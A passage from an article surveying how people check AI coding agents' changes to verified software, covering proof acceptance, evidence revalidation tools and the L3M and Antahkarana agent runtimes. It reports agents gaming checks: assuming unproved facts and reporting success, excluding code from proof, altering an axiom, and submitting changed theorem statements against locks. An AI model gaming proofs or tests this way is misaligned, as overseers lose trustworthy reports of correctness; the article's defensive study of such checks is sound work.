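Two repairs are harder to classify. In one, an optimization that moves constant calculations out of loops was correct, but its certificates were wrong in certain cases, so the agent disabled the optimization in those cases. Rinard calls this an engineering decision, and the compiled programs are no worse, since the checker had already been discarding those results. But the agent's instructions were to eliminate rejections, which it can do by either fixing an optimization or disabling it, and a count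 of repairs doesn't distinguish the two.

### What to check besides the proof

The repair agent's instructions emphasized that Axon's main theorems must be preserved. Lean wouldn't have enforced this, because a proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its stated theorem but doesn't compare that theorem with earlier versions.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent tries again. This is right about proofs, but an agent with access to the whole project can also change what needs proving. Suppose a theorem states that the date parser returns an error for every text that names no real date. The agent could weaken the theorem, change the definition of "real date" to allow any day up to 31, or add an axiom, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. In each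 case the checker would correctly accept the new proof, but the parser could still turn 30 February into 2 March.

Agents sometimes change what is to be proved. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write and verify security software. In the first attempt at one encryption scheme, the agent told the prover to assume facts it had failed to prove, then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and banned the practice, but the agent later excluded pieces of code from proof instead. The proved statement can also differ from the claimed one without such a shortcut. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying mathematics papers by OpenAI's models didn't state the theorem the paper claimed.

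Anyone who accepts an agent's proof therefore has to check more than the proof. Zhou and colleagues use a separate validation procedure to decide which of RAIN's proofs count as successes. For a change to verified software, such a procedure needs four parts.

The acceptance system keeps its own copy of the theorem statement and compares it with the one in the candidate. The comparison has to include every definition the theorem uses, directly or indirectly. It is simplest when the agent may edit only the proof, as in RAIN, where the agent rewrites a marked region of the file. RAIN uses a parser built for Rocq to find where a statement ends, because a full stop can also appear inside a comment or a string.

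Rocq and Lean let people leave a proof unfinished during development and return to it later. An ordinary Rocq check reports no error for such a gap. RAIN looks for these gaps, treats each one as a failure, and shows the agent what remained to be proved.

Both proof assistants can list every axiom on which a theorem ultimately depends, including any unfinished lemma (a smaller theorem used in the proof). The acceptance system compares this list with a list of permitted axioms. It has to compare the axioms' statements as well as their names. When the agent repaired Axon's comparison of decimal numbers, it added no axiom but changed the statement of an existing one about how the processor compares them.

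Proof assistants save the results for files they have already checked, so a quick build may rely on a result from before the edit. The acceptance system should do a clean rebuild, which discards all saved results and rechecks everything from the source text. It should use its own copy of the proof assistant and its own build settings, which the agent can't edit.

A change can be correct even if it alters a theorem's statement, a definition or an axiom. Axon's theorems refer to the processor model, so correcting the model changed what the theorems meant without changing their wording. Comparing the definitions would have flagged this improvement. A project could therefore let a program accept changes that leave the statements, definitions and axioms the same, and send the rest to a person with the authority to decide.

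### Faults that the proofs missed

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used coding agents to write a collection of code in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. The collection includes encryption routines and the protocols that use them. The agents wrote all but about 1,800 of its 77,700 lines. SPARK's prover verified all 49,280 proof obligations, but the code still contained defects.

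For most of the modules, the proofs had to show only that the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it. Hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange method also had proofs that they compute the right result. Other checks had to establish that the rest do.

One defect was in a program for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. Both ends of a connection compute their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The standard requires

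$$HASH(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, session\_id),$$

where $\|$ means joining values end to end, but the agent had swapped $H$ and $X$. No obligation mentioned the order, so the proofs went through. The opening exchange worked too, since it depends only on $H$. The mistake came to light when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation that other people had written. Two copies of the agent's own program would have computed the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly.

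Published test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, revealed another mistake. FrodoKEM, a key-agreement scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proofs succeeded and the code passed the test vectors for that size, but it failed those for the larger sizes.

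A proof that a program computes the right answer doesn't cover how long it takes, so timing needed a separate check. If a program takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, an attacker who measures the time may be able to work out the key. Philipp used two existing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and required several of the encryption routines to pass them before being accepted. A pass is weaker evidence than a proof, because the tools could miss a leak that they never trigger.

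These checks worked because the answers came from OpenSSH and the published vectors, which the agent didn't control. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both. Philipp did not separately audit the tests the agents generated.

For FrodoKEM, a junior developer had taken about six weeks to write comparable code and proofs, whereas the agent needed about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but notes that the estimate rests on this one comparison.

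### Reviewing specifications instead of proofs

No reviewer will read 1.6 million lines of proof about a 6,657-line kernel. According to the xv6 study, people don't have to inspect the proofs because Rocq checks them, which it counts as a benefit of using agents. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that no human has read it. Reviewers can spend the time saved on the specification, which is usually much shorter and which no checker can judge.

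Several teams have had agents write proofs while people controlled the specifications. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of parts of a widely used decompression library. Over 1,595 sessions, agents wrote the proofs and updated them after approved revisions, while people kept authority over the specifications and models. The paper cites an experience report by Wang on finishing the proofs of CertiGC, a garbage collector, with AI assistance. For *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026), researchers wrote the definitions, the theorems and a paper proof of roughly 100 pages. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then produced the Rocq proofs in about two weeks. That time doesn't include the researchers' work on paper, which had already resolved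 most of the conceptual difficulties.

Philipp also let the agents write the specifications, with a person reviewing them against the published standards. This takes less labour, but the reviewer's job is harder because they have to notice what is missing. The SSH specification, for example, did not state the order of the four values.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified, because such systems can still have bugs and people mean very different things by the phrase. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells help with those choices, but the SSH and FrodoKEM defects support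 their argument.

The model can be wrong even when the specification is right. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran a fuzzer on a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The proof had assumed that the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, was correct.

One way to reduce the number of assumptions is to prove properties of the compiled program, because such a proof doesn't depend on the compiler. A compiler bug could invalidate any of Philipp's guarantees. Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled code, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but far more common. In both projects, the processor model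 remains in the trusted base.

People can also test whatever they still have to trust, as ACDC did by running Axon's processor model alongside a real processor. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description against real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The remaining programs, about 850, all turned out to be known edge cases. Attempting a proof can also expose errors in a model, as when the xv6 team found a bug in the RISC-V model they were relying on, along with 11 in the kernel.

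To catch omissions like the one in the SSH program, Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read, alongside the prose. The correct order of the four values would then have been a proof obligation, and the agent's code would have failed it. Philipp also suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing their results. It is not known how often they would make the same mistake, but agents now make this easy to test.

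When software has no published standard, the existing version can serve as the specification for a change that is supposed to preserve behaviour. Axon's checker only compares the new version with the old, so it works without any information about what the program is for. Nobody has to list the behaviours worth keeping, but the new version also inherits the old one's mistakes. Most changes are meant to alter something, and for those somebody has to state which differences are allowed.

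## Deciding which earlier evidence still holds

A mature system comes with years of evidence, including tests, code reviews and perhaps some proofs. When an agent changes the system, some of that evidence stops supporting what it used to support. Someone has to find out which parts no longer hold and whether the rest is enough.

### Rerunning everything

The simplest approach is to run every check again after every change. Amazon began doing this in November 2016 with proofs about s2n, its implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The proofs covered the random-number generator, the handshake that opens a connection, and HMAC, a method for detecting altered messages. In roughly the first year the proofs ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times.

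The proofs needed so little upkeep because they were largely automatic. The SAW tool translates the C code into a logical formula and uses solvers to compare it with a specification, so developers can usually rewrite the inside of a function without changing the proof. The engineers also kept deliberately broken versions of the code and confirmed that the proofs failed on them, because a tool that had stopped checking anything would otherwise have appeared to succeed.

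The engineers limited what each run covered to keep it short. A TLS message can be 16 kilobytes long, but the HMAC proofs checked only six message sizes, for each of three key sizes and six hash functions. Checking those 108 combinations took about ten minutes. A separate proof that HMAC is secure as specified ran only when the specification changed.

According to *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng, 2024), all the proofs for AWS-LC, a related Amazon library, must pass before a change goes in. A full run takes 30 minutes, and about 16 of the 616 changes proposed in 2023 needed a proof repaired. One run for each of the 616 would take about 300 hours, which is little computing time for a library that protects customer data.

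A failed rerun shows that a proof no longer applies but not what to do about it. In *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*, the developer lrstewart reported that s2n's HMAC proof depended on exactly how OpenSSL, a library s2n can use for hashing, laid out certain data in memory. The proof broke when s2n switched to a newer hashing interface. lrstewart didn't mention any fault in HMAC itself, and suggested either updating the proof or giving up s2n's own HMAC code, which would make the proof unnecessary.

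The random-number generator is an example of the second case. In March 2026, *refactor(rand): deprecate internal DRBG implementation* (kaukabrizvi, 2026) removed the generator along with its proofs and many of its tests. s2n now gets its random numbers from the underlying cryptographic library or the operating system, and the developers of those systems are responsible for getting the numbers right. But s2n still needs the numbers to be unpredictable, so the obligation remains even though the code is gone. One reviewer argued for keeping the tests regardless of where the numbers came from, and kaukabrizvi restored several of them. All 54 automatic checks had passed, and rerunning everything would not have raised this issue because a deleted proof can't fail.

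Some evidence can't be rerun. A program can't repeat a person's judgement that a specification describes the right thing. If the old version ran for six months without an incident, collecting the same evidence for the new one would take another six months.

### What a piece of evidence depends on

For evidence like this, and for checks too slow to repeat, someone has to work out which results the change could have affected. A result can stop applying even if nobody touched the code it was about. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a way to track the evidence behind AI-assisted engineering, with each item's dependencies listed. These can include source code, requirements, tools, hardware, AI models and somebody's authority. A new compiler may invalidate tests of a device's firmware but not the approval of its requirements. A new AI model may invalidate a review that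 the old model helped with. When nobody can tell whether a dependency has changed, the proposal doesn't allow the evidence to be reused.

Dependencies can be recorded too coarsely. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) point out in *EA-Graph* that a coding agent's notes typically record where it checked a claim but not the content it checked the claim against. They generated projects with 96 behaviours each, then changed some of the logic and some individual entries in lookup tables without breaking compilation. Treating every behaviour that relied on a changed file as suspect flagged about 88 of the 96, although only about 17 were affected.

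Their system instead stores a digest of the particular entry or piece of logic that each claim relied on. Besides "affected" and "unaffected", it allows the answer "unprovable" when something has changed but the agent can't see the new content. In that case, the agent keeps the last verified code but stops claiming that it is right. In all seven test projects, a small model judged its earlier claims more accurately with these records than with prose notes or no notes. A larger model scored perfectly with the records, but often did so without them too.

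Good records of dependencies can also save work. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, applies them to review comments. Suppose a reviewer notices that a function accepts a quantity of −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. A developer fixes this in a helper function and marks the comment as resolved. Later, someone edits the helper so that it accepts zero. The comment still shows as resolved, and the function it was attached to hasn't changed.

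Alenezi's procedure, REVAL, stores the tests behind each resolution together with the text of all the code those tests used. It reruns them only when some of that text changes. In 6,420 comparisons on small synthetic Python programs, it always reached the same verdict as rerunning everything, with 34% fewer test runs. The tests were so fast that the bookkeeping took more time than it saved. Alenezi estimates that REVAL saves time overall when a test takes longer than about 0.4 milliseconds, as most tests of real systems do.

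REVAL's guarantee requires a complete record of dependencies, which is hard to get for a test that reads files or the clock. The guarantee also doesn't improve the tests themselves. When the tests came from the review comments alone, REVAL reported a problem as resolved in 13% of the cases where it was still present.

### Whether the remaining evidence is enough

After discarding outdated evidence, someone still has to decide whether the rest supports the change. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) turns this decision into a calculation. An assurance envelope is the least resource-intensive set of existing evidence that re-establishes everything a particular change must preserve.

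The calculation starts from a list of obligations, such as "the project builds" or "a rejected action never takes effect". The evidence consists of results from earlier tool runs. Each result holds only in a specific context, which includes the compiler and its options, the dependencies, the runtime and the analyses that actually ran. Rules specify which obligations follow from others.

The closure of a set of evidence is everything that follows from it. To compute it, a program starts with the obligations that the evidence establishes directly. It then applies every rule whose premises are all met, adds the conclusions, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Let $R$ be the obligations that the change requires, $S$ the selected evidence and $Cn(S)$ its closure. The evidence is sufficient when

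$$R \subseteq Cn(S).$$

Suppose evidence $e_a$ establishes $a$, evidence $e_b$ establishes $b$, and the rule $a \wedge b \Rightarrow c$ holds. If the change requires $c$, then $e_a$ alone isn't enough, because its closure is $\{a\}$. Together, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are sufficient, because their closure is $\{a, b, c\}$. If other evidence, $e_c$, establishes $c$ directly, it also suffices alone, and the envelope is whichever of $\{e_a, e_b\}$ and $\{e_c\}$ takes fewer resources.

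Goswami uses a standard optimizer to find the set that requires the least work. A separate program then recomputes the closure, which keeps the optimizer out of the trusted base. With 500 pieces of evidence, the median search took under 20 milliseconds, but some smaller problems with many alternative ways to meet each obligation reached the one-minute limit.

#### Three cases from earlier agent projects

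Goswami applied the method to records of software that coding agents, mainly Claude and Codex, had written earlier. The records for two Rust programs covered whether each program built, how it responded to single events across 30 state-event combinations, and how it handled 781 sequences of up to four events. One program passed all three checks, and the other failed only on the sequences.

Both programs have sufficient evidence if a change requires only a working build and correct responses to single events. If the change also requires correct behaviour over sequences of events, even all of the second program's evidence is insufficient. In that case the calculation finds no envelope, whereas a count of passed checks would have shown two out of three.

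In the IronBlocks case, the obligation was that the software never commits an invalid action. One piece of evidence showed that a check recognized invalid actions, and another showed that the check's decision controlled what the software committed. Both were needed, because the software could still commit an invalid action if it ignored the check or if the check failed to recognize the action as invalid.

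A simple table linking each piece of evidence to the obligation it supports would lose this distinction, because it treats joint premises as if each were enough by itself. Goswami tested such a scheme, and for IronBlocks it accepted either item alone. On a benchmark of 249 generated problems, it falsely reported coverage in 135 of 267 evaluations. It made this error in every evaluation from the groups of problems built around joint premises and in none of the other 132. The 135 therefore reflects how many such problems Goswami generated, and how common they are in real projects is unknown.

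In the third case, a version of the video game Pong, the requirements changed. The game had 21 tests, all passing. A new requirement set a minimum for the horizontal share of the ball's speed, presumably to stop it from bouncing up and down for too long:

$$\frac{|v_x|}{\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}} \ge 0.5.$$

According to the project's documentation, the value was 0.481 before a repair and 0.500 after it. Before the repair, the ball travelled at about 61 degrees to the horizontal, over the limit of 60. The 21 tests kept passing even though the game did not meet the new requirement. The old evidence was still valid for the repaired game, but the envelope now needed a second item that measured the angle.

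#### Missing obligations and wrong rules

An envelope's reliability depends on its list of obligations and its rules. Goswami wrote both by hand for these cases and says that building a complete list is still an unsolved problem. If nobody lists "rejects 30 February" as an obligation for the date parser, the calculation will count the evidence as sufficient even if none of it covers that case.

A wrong rule can do as much damage. Suppose someone adds the rule that correct responses to single events imply correct behaviour over sequences. The failing Rust program would then count as having sufficient evidence, even though it is recorded as failing on sequences. Both the rules and the list therefore belong in the trusted base.

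Goswami also assumes it is already known which evidence still applies after a change, so the method needs something like REVAL or EA-Graph to identify that evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether agents make better changes when they receive an envelope.

### Keeping a human review valid

Reviews of theorem statements are among the evidence that can't be rerun, because only a person can judge whether a theorem has its intended meaning. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records these judgements and withdraws them when something they relied on changes.

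Their example is a function called clamp, which moves a number $x$ into the range from $lo$ to $hi$:

$$clamp(lo, hi, x) = \max(lo, \min(hi, x)).$$

One theorem states that if $lo \le hi$, the result is never above $hi$. A reviewer, Alice, wonders whether the condition is needed. ProofPatch removes it, searches for a counterexample, and finds $lo = 1$, $hi = 0$, $x = 1$, where the result is 1, which is above $hi$. The condition is therefore needed, and Alice accepts the theorem.

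ProofPatch stores her decision as a receipt. The receipt contains a digest of the informal description she compared the theorem with, a digest of the formal statement, and a digest of the environment, including the versions of Lean and its libraries. It also has a digest covering every definition in the project that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. For a theorem or definition $d$, this last digest is

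$$R(d) = H\big(F(d), \{(u, R(u)) : u \in D(d)\}\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $F(d)$ is the digest of $d$ itself, and $D(d)$ is the set of things it refers to. Because each $R(u)$ is computed in the same way, a change at the bottom of a chain of definitions alters every digest above it. Proofs don't enter into it, since Lean rechecks those anyway.

Alice can also lock a statement or definition, which blocks any change that alters it. Under the example project's policy, accepting a theorem locks its statement. Alice locks the definition of clamp as well.

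Later, an agent rewrites clamp as $\min(hi, \max(lo, x))$. The two versions agree whenever $lo \le hi$, but $clamp(5, 0, 7)$ used to be 5 and is now 0. Every proof still works, and a comparison of the files shows one changed line. ProofPatch blocks the change because clamp is locked, and sends six of the project's seven receipts back for another review. Three of the six concern theorems about a function called score, which depend on clamp because score uses it, even though their statements never mention it. The seventh receipt is for an unrelated theorem, so ProofPatch keeps it.

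In this case all the reviewed theorems still mean what the reviewers intended, so they can confirm their decisions. The only real change is to ranges where $lo$ is greater than $hi$, and a person has to decide whether that matters.

#### Changes that don't affect the meaning

To avoid requiring a new review after every cosmetic edit, ProofPatch compares statements in the form that Lean's checker uses, after Lean has expanded all notation and filled in everything the author left implicit, so new notation or formatting makes no difference. If the digests still differ, ProofPatch uses Lean to check whether the old and new versions are equal by definition, by expanding definitions and computing. When someone rewrites clamp as the equivalent "if ... then ... else" expression, this check succeeds and every receipt remains valid.

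If a theorem disappears and one with identical digests appears under another name, ProofPatch transfers the locks and receipts to the new name, provided there is only one possible match. If the name and the statement change together, ProofPatch treats this as a deletion and an addition, so the review doesn't carry over.

#### How many reviews come back

Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions to files in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. They created an artificial receipt for every theorem in the earlier revisions, 12,898 in all, and compared ProofPatch with methods that use only text.

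| What the method compares | Reviews sent back | Sent back needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of each statement | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Text of the whole file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| Text of each statement, everything it names, and nearby settings | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by construction, because Che and colleagues used ProofPatch's own criterion for change to decide which reviews needed repeating. That criterion is cautious. Of the 118, 26 were for theorems that still stated the same facts after a definition changed, but Lean couldn't confirm this without a proof. The other rows are more informative, since they show how many reviews a text comparison either misses or repeats unnecessarily.

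The test also didn't cover updates to Lean or Mathlib, because Che and colleagues checked both revisions in each pair against the same version of Mathlib. Such an update changes the environment, which sends every affected project's receipts back for review and breaks its locks. A project that updated Mathlib every month would have to repeat all its reviews every month.

The experimenters also tried to get a language model to break the locks. They altered 50 theorems, mostly making them false, locked the altered statements and asked the model to prove them. In 200 attempts, the model usually gave up or returned a file that Lean rejected. Thirteen times it returned a file with a changed statement or an unfinished proof, and ProofPatch rejected all 13. In one of these files, the model had restored a condition that the experimenters had removed. The correction was mathematically right, but the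 model had no authority to change the statement.

ProofPatch preserves a mistaken review as reliably as a good one. When its automatic challenges find a fault in a statement, they are usually right, but they flagged only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements in a collection of 1,527. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent theorems that didn't express the intended claim.

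### How errors add when certificates are chained

A receipt is either valid or not, but some evidence shows only that behaviour has hardly changed. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proposes certificates of this weaker kind for replacing part of an AI coding workflow, such as the prompt or the model, when the output varies from run to run.

The certificate has to declare which outcomes count as equivalent. It then limits how far the replacement can shift the probabilities of the different classes of outcome. Priami measures the shift by

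$$TV(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_u |\alpha(u) - \beta(u)|,$$

where $\alpha(u)$ and $\beta(u)$ are the old and new probabilities of class $u$. If correct programs fall from 60% to 57% and one kind of faulty program becomes 3 points more common, the distance is 0.03.

A workflow has several stages, such as interpreting the prompt, writing the code and checking it. Each stage has a defect $\eta_i$, the largest distance between its outputs for two inputs that count as equivalent. A stage can add its own defect but can't amplify the difference it receives. If the inputs start at a distance of $\epsilon_0$, then for any outcome $A$ that the certificate covers,

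$$|\Pr\nolimits_{old}(A) - \Pr\nolimits_{new}(A)| \le \epsilon_0 + \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_n.$$

If $\epsilon_0 = 0.01$ and each of three stages has a defect of 0.02, the probability of any covered outcome can change by at most 7 percentage points.

The actual distance may be much smaller than the bound. Priami's example compares a request for a sorted copy of a list with a similar prompt that the system interprets 5% of the time as a request to reorder the original list. The bound is 0.05 at every stage, but the actual distance is 0.05 after the prompt has been interpreted, 0.0275 in the kinds of program written, and 0.005 in the checker's verdicts. Priami chose these probabilities to illustrate the theory, and no language model was involved.

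Certificates for consecutive parts of a workflow can be joined only if they use the same definition of equivalence where they meet. For example, if the first certificate covers only the list a program returns, a program that sorts a copy counts as equivalent to one that sorts the original in place. That certificate can't be joined to one that requires the original list to be unchanged. A certificate that distinguishes more outcomes can replace one that distinguishes fewer, but not the other way round.

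When the definitions match, the defects add, and so do the chances that the statistical estimates are wrong. If two certificates each have a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. Exact preservation, like CertiBlock's, has a defect of zero, whereas any larger defect uses part of an error budget.

Measuring small defects takes a lot of data. By Priami's formula, with five classes of outcome, it takes about 30,000 runs of each of two prompts to estimate the distance between them to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. All the runs have to use the same version of the model, so the estimate no longer applies if the provider updates it.

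## Invariants held fixed while the system changes: L3M and Antahkarana

Deciding which evidence survives a change would be easier if a few properties survived every change. L3M and Antahkarana are runtimes for AI agents, meaning programs that carry out a language model's requests and return the results to it. Both are designed so that agents can add tools or change rules, but every version must satisfy a short list of invariants.

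*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a runtime written at Amazon in Lean, the proof language that Axon's compiler also uses. Most of the runtime's invariants concern an agent's authority, meaning what it may read, write or contact, rather than the correctness of its work. An agent running in L3M could still rewrite the date parser and edit the failing test if it had permission to write to the directories containing both files.

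### Permissions in a program's type

Every value in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and Lean will not build a program whose types don't fit together. L3M uses types to control permissions. Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each permission in the grant. The network token contains the hosts the agent may contact, and the file token contains the directories it may write to.

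Every function that touches the network or the file system needs the matching token as an input. Only one module can create each kind of token, so code without a network token can't express a network request. An instruction hidden in a web page may cause the model to request anything, but it can't give the model a token. Eisenach and colleagues assume that such attacks succeed and aim only to limit the damage to what the grant allows.

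L3M's runtime and the theorems about it are both written in Lean, so a theorem can refer to the function that runs. CertiBlock had no such link between its Lean model of Scratch and its Python checker. One of L3M's theorems is that the function for checking file paths never accepts a path leading out of the agent's directories. If an edit to the function makes this false, the proof fails and Lean won't build the new version. Each build therefore revalidates the property, and nobody has to work out which proofs an edit affected.

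The theorem covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could still lead outside, so L3M checks for links when it opens a file. The rule that no other module creates a token is also unproven. A linter, a program that searches code for forbidden patterns, enforces it during every build.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

An agent that keeps opening every file in a project to collect "TODO" comments can write a Lean program to do it. The program becomes one of the agent's tools the next time it starts, if it passes three checks:

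1. The program must be a single expression in a restricted vocabulary, with no unsafe code and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. L3M checks the program's form before Lean processes it, because processing Lean code can itself run code.
2. The program must declare which kinds of access it uses, and its type gives it no others. The TODO counter declares only file reading. If it also tried to fetch a web page, it would fail the type check.
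3. The agent's own tokens must cover everything the program declares.

A person can see what a tool may do by reading its declaration. The tool can access only what its author could already access, but it may do much more with that access. For example, an agent that edited files one at a time can write a tool that edits thousands.

Eisenach and colleagues proved that a program accepted by these checks contains no forbidden kind of expression and directly names only permitted constants. They also argue that the checks together confine a malicious program, and they test this, but they haven't proved it for the whole loading process.

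### Bounding a child's authority

An agent can start child agents, each with its own grant. L3M compares every part of the requested grant with the parent's, including network hosts, files and the right to start further children. If any part exceeds the parent's, L3M refuses the whole request instead of trimming it.

Eisenach and colleagues proved that a descendant's grant can extend beyond the one a person gave the first agent. L3M keeps all its data in Git, a version-control system, and a child receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The correct theorem bounds the descendant's grant by the original grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail. The theorem doesn't apply once a person gives an agent a new grant, because people can grant whatever they like.

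A parent also lends its children a budget, counted in calls to the language model. If a parent with limit $L$ lends $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and has $a$ left, then

$$c_1 + \dots + c_n + a \le L.$$

A parent with 100 calls that lends 40 and 30 has at most 30 left. The proof covers one round of lending. Extending it to a whole run, in which children return unused calls and parents lend them again, would require another invariant.

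### What each proof rests on

Theorems that Lean accepts can have different trusted bases. Some proofs rely only on Lean's kernel, the small component that checks each step. Others rely on the result of a compiled calculation, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Still others rely on assumptions about the outside world.

L3M's manifest labels each of its main claims as relying on the kernel alone, compiled evaluation or a named assumption. A program computes the label from the proof, so readers don't have to trust the author's account. This is possible because Lean records every axiom a proof depends on, as The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains. Lean treats the result of a compiled calculation as an axiom. It used to record all such results under the same general axioms, which didn't show how many there were or where they came from. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced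 that each calculation would get its own axiom, with a link to the step that introduced it.

A named assumption is a condition written into the theorem itself, where readers can see it. For example, L3M saves a file's old contents in Git before an agent changes the file. The theorem about undoing the change states that if Git returns the data it stored, the restored file has the same bytes as the original. Eisenach and colleagues also record what observation would show each assumption to be false.

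| Guarantee | Rests on | Not covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| File tools can't name a path outside the agent's directories | Kernel | Symbolic links |
| An agent gets no token that its grant doesn't confer | Kernel | Forged tokens |
| A tool written by an agent uses only permitted constants | Kernel | Constants it uses indirectly, and Lean's processing of the source |
| An edited file can be restored | Kernel and an assumption about Git | Anything already sent to another machine |

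A manifest like this can compute the middle column but not the last one, because what a theorem leaves out doesn't appear in its proof. The largest omission is the system as a whole, since each theorem covers a single check. Eisenach and colleagues say they have no theorem about the safety of an entire session.

### Approval of exact bytes

A Makefile contains commands for building a program. An L3M agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a digest of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts its commands call, similar to the digests in CertiBlock's certificates. L3M stores the digest where no agent can write. Before running the Makefile, L3M computes the digest again, and if even one byte has changed, it won't run the file until a person approves the new version. The model also can't add arguments to the command.

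This way, an edit withdraws the approval automatically, and nobody has to notice the edit or judge its importance. ProofPatch is designed to keep a review valid when only the wording of a theorem changes, whereas L3M requires a new approval even if the agent only fixed a typo in a comment. That is a reasonable trade-off for a short file that rarely changes.

The approval covers only the files in the digest, and these needn't include everything the commands read. Suppose a person approves a Makefile that runs the date parser's tests, but the expected answers are in a data file outside the digest. The agent could change the expected answer for 30 February to 2 March, and the approval would remain valid. To prevent this, the person would have to approve the data file too.

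### Agents that improve agents, or L3M itself

L3M records everything its agents do, and a parent can read its descendants' records. Eisenach and colleagues describe how an agent could use these records to improve other agents. In their example, the parent of two code-reviewing agents summarizes their records and proposes better instructions. A person reads the proposed changes and publishes them, because no grant allows an agent to write to the shared instructions. The example illustrates what L3M makes possible, but Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from it.

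Agents could also work on L3M's own source code. As with Axon, Lean wouldn't stop an agent from weakening a theorem to fit its change, and the agent could also alter the program that scores its work. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that someone other than the optimizing agent must hold the specification and evaluation criteria, under a separate grant, and that the evaluation must also check the assumptions each proof uses.

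A tool called comparator can enforce part of this. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a trusted person first writes a file containing the theorem statements without proofs. Comparator builds the submitted version in a sandbox, compares its statements and definitions with the trusted file, checks its axioms, and runs several independently written proof checkers. The reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed proofs by AI.

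Using comparator on L3M would take some care, because L3M's theorems mention functions that an agent might be improving. If the trusted file fixed the definition of the path-checking function, comparator would reject every improvement to it. The file can instead leave that function blank for the candidate to fill in, and fix only the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, such as what counts as being inside a directory. Someone other than the agent should decide which definitions belong to the specification and which to the implementation.

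### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work agents could do under L3M's restrictions, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. In each task, an agent works in a software environment and the task's own tests grade the result. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times. In L3M, a tool is "tame" if the runtime can undo its effects or a token limits its reach in advance. A shell, which runs arbitrary commands, is not tame.

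| Runtime and tools | Tasks solved in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M, tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. The ratio is lower, 18 to 34, when counting successful attempts instead of tasks. Agents completed 10 tasks with the programs they wrote for themselves and 9 without them, though nobody had adjusted the prompt to encourage using such programs. Claude Code's lead is harder to interpret because its shell could reach the network and its developers had optimized its prompts and tool descriptions, which L3M's developers had not yet done.

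In another test, a second model reviewed every shell command. It redirected about 6% of them to a tame tool. The two models never reached agreement on 2.4%, and L3M would ask a person to decide in those cases. Review increased the number of model calls by roughly 85% and had no clear effect on the success rate.

The evaluation doesn't test the guarantees, because nobody attacked the runtime or had agents make a series of changes to it during these runs. The case for preservation therefore depends on the theorems and on the unproved parts around them.

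### Antahkarana: tests written before the feature

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) took the second runtime, Antahkarana, through a series of changes. The paper has one author, and all its results concern this runtime.

The main rule is to write a feature's acceptance tests before the feature itself. Each test must check a falsifiable claim, such as "no injected instruction causes a real action", and a program must be able to decide whether it passes. Every change triggers a rerun of all the tests, including those for earlier features.

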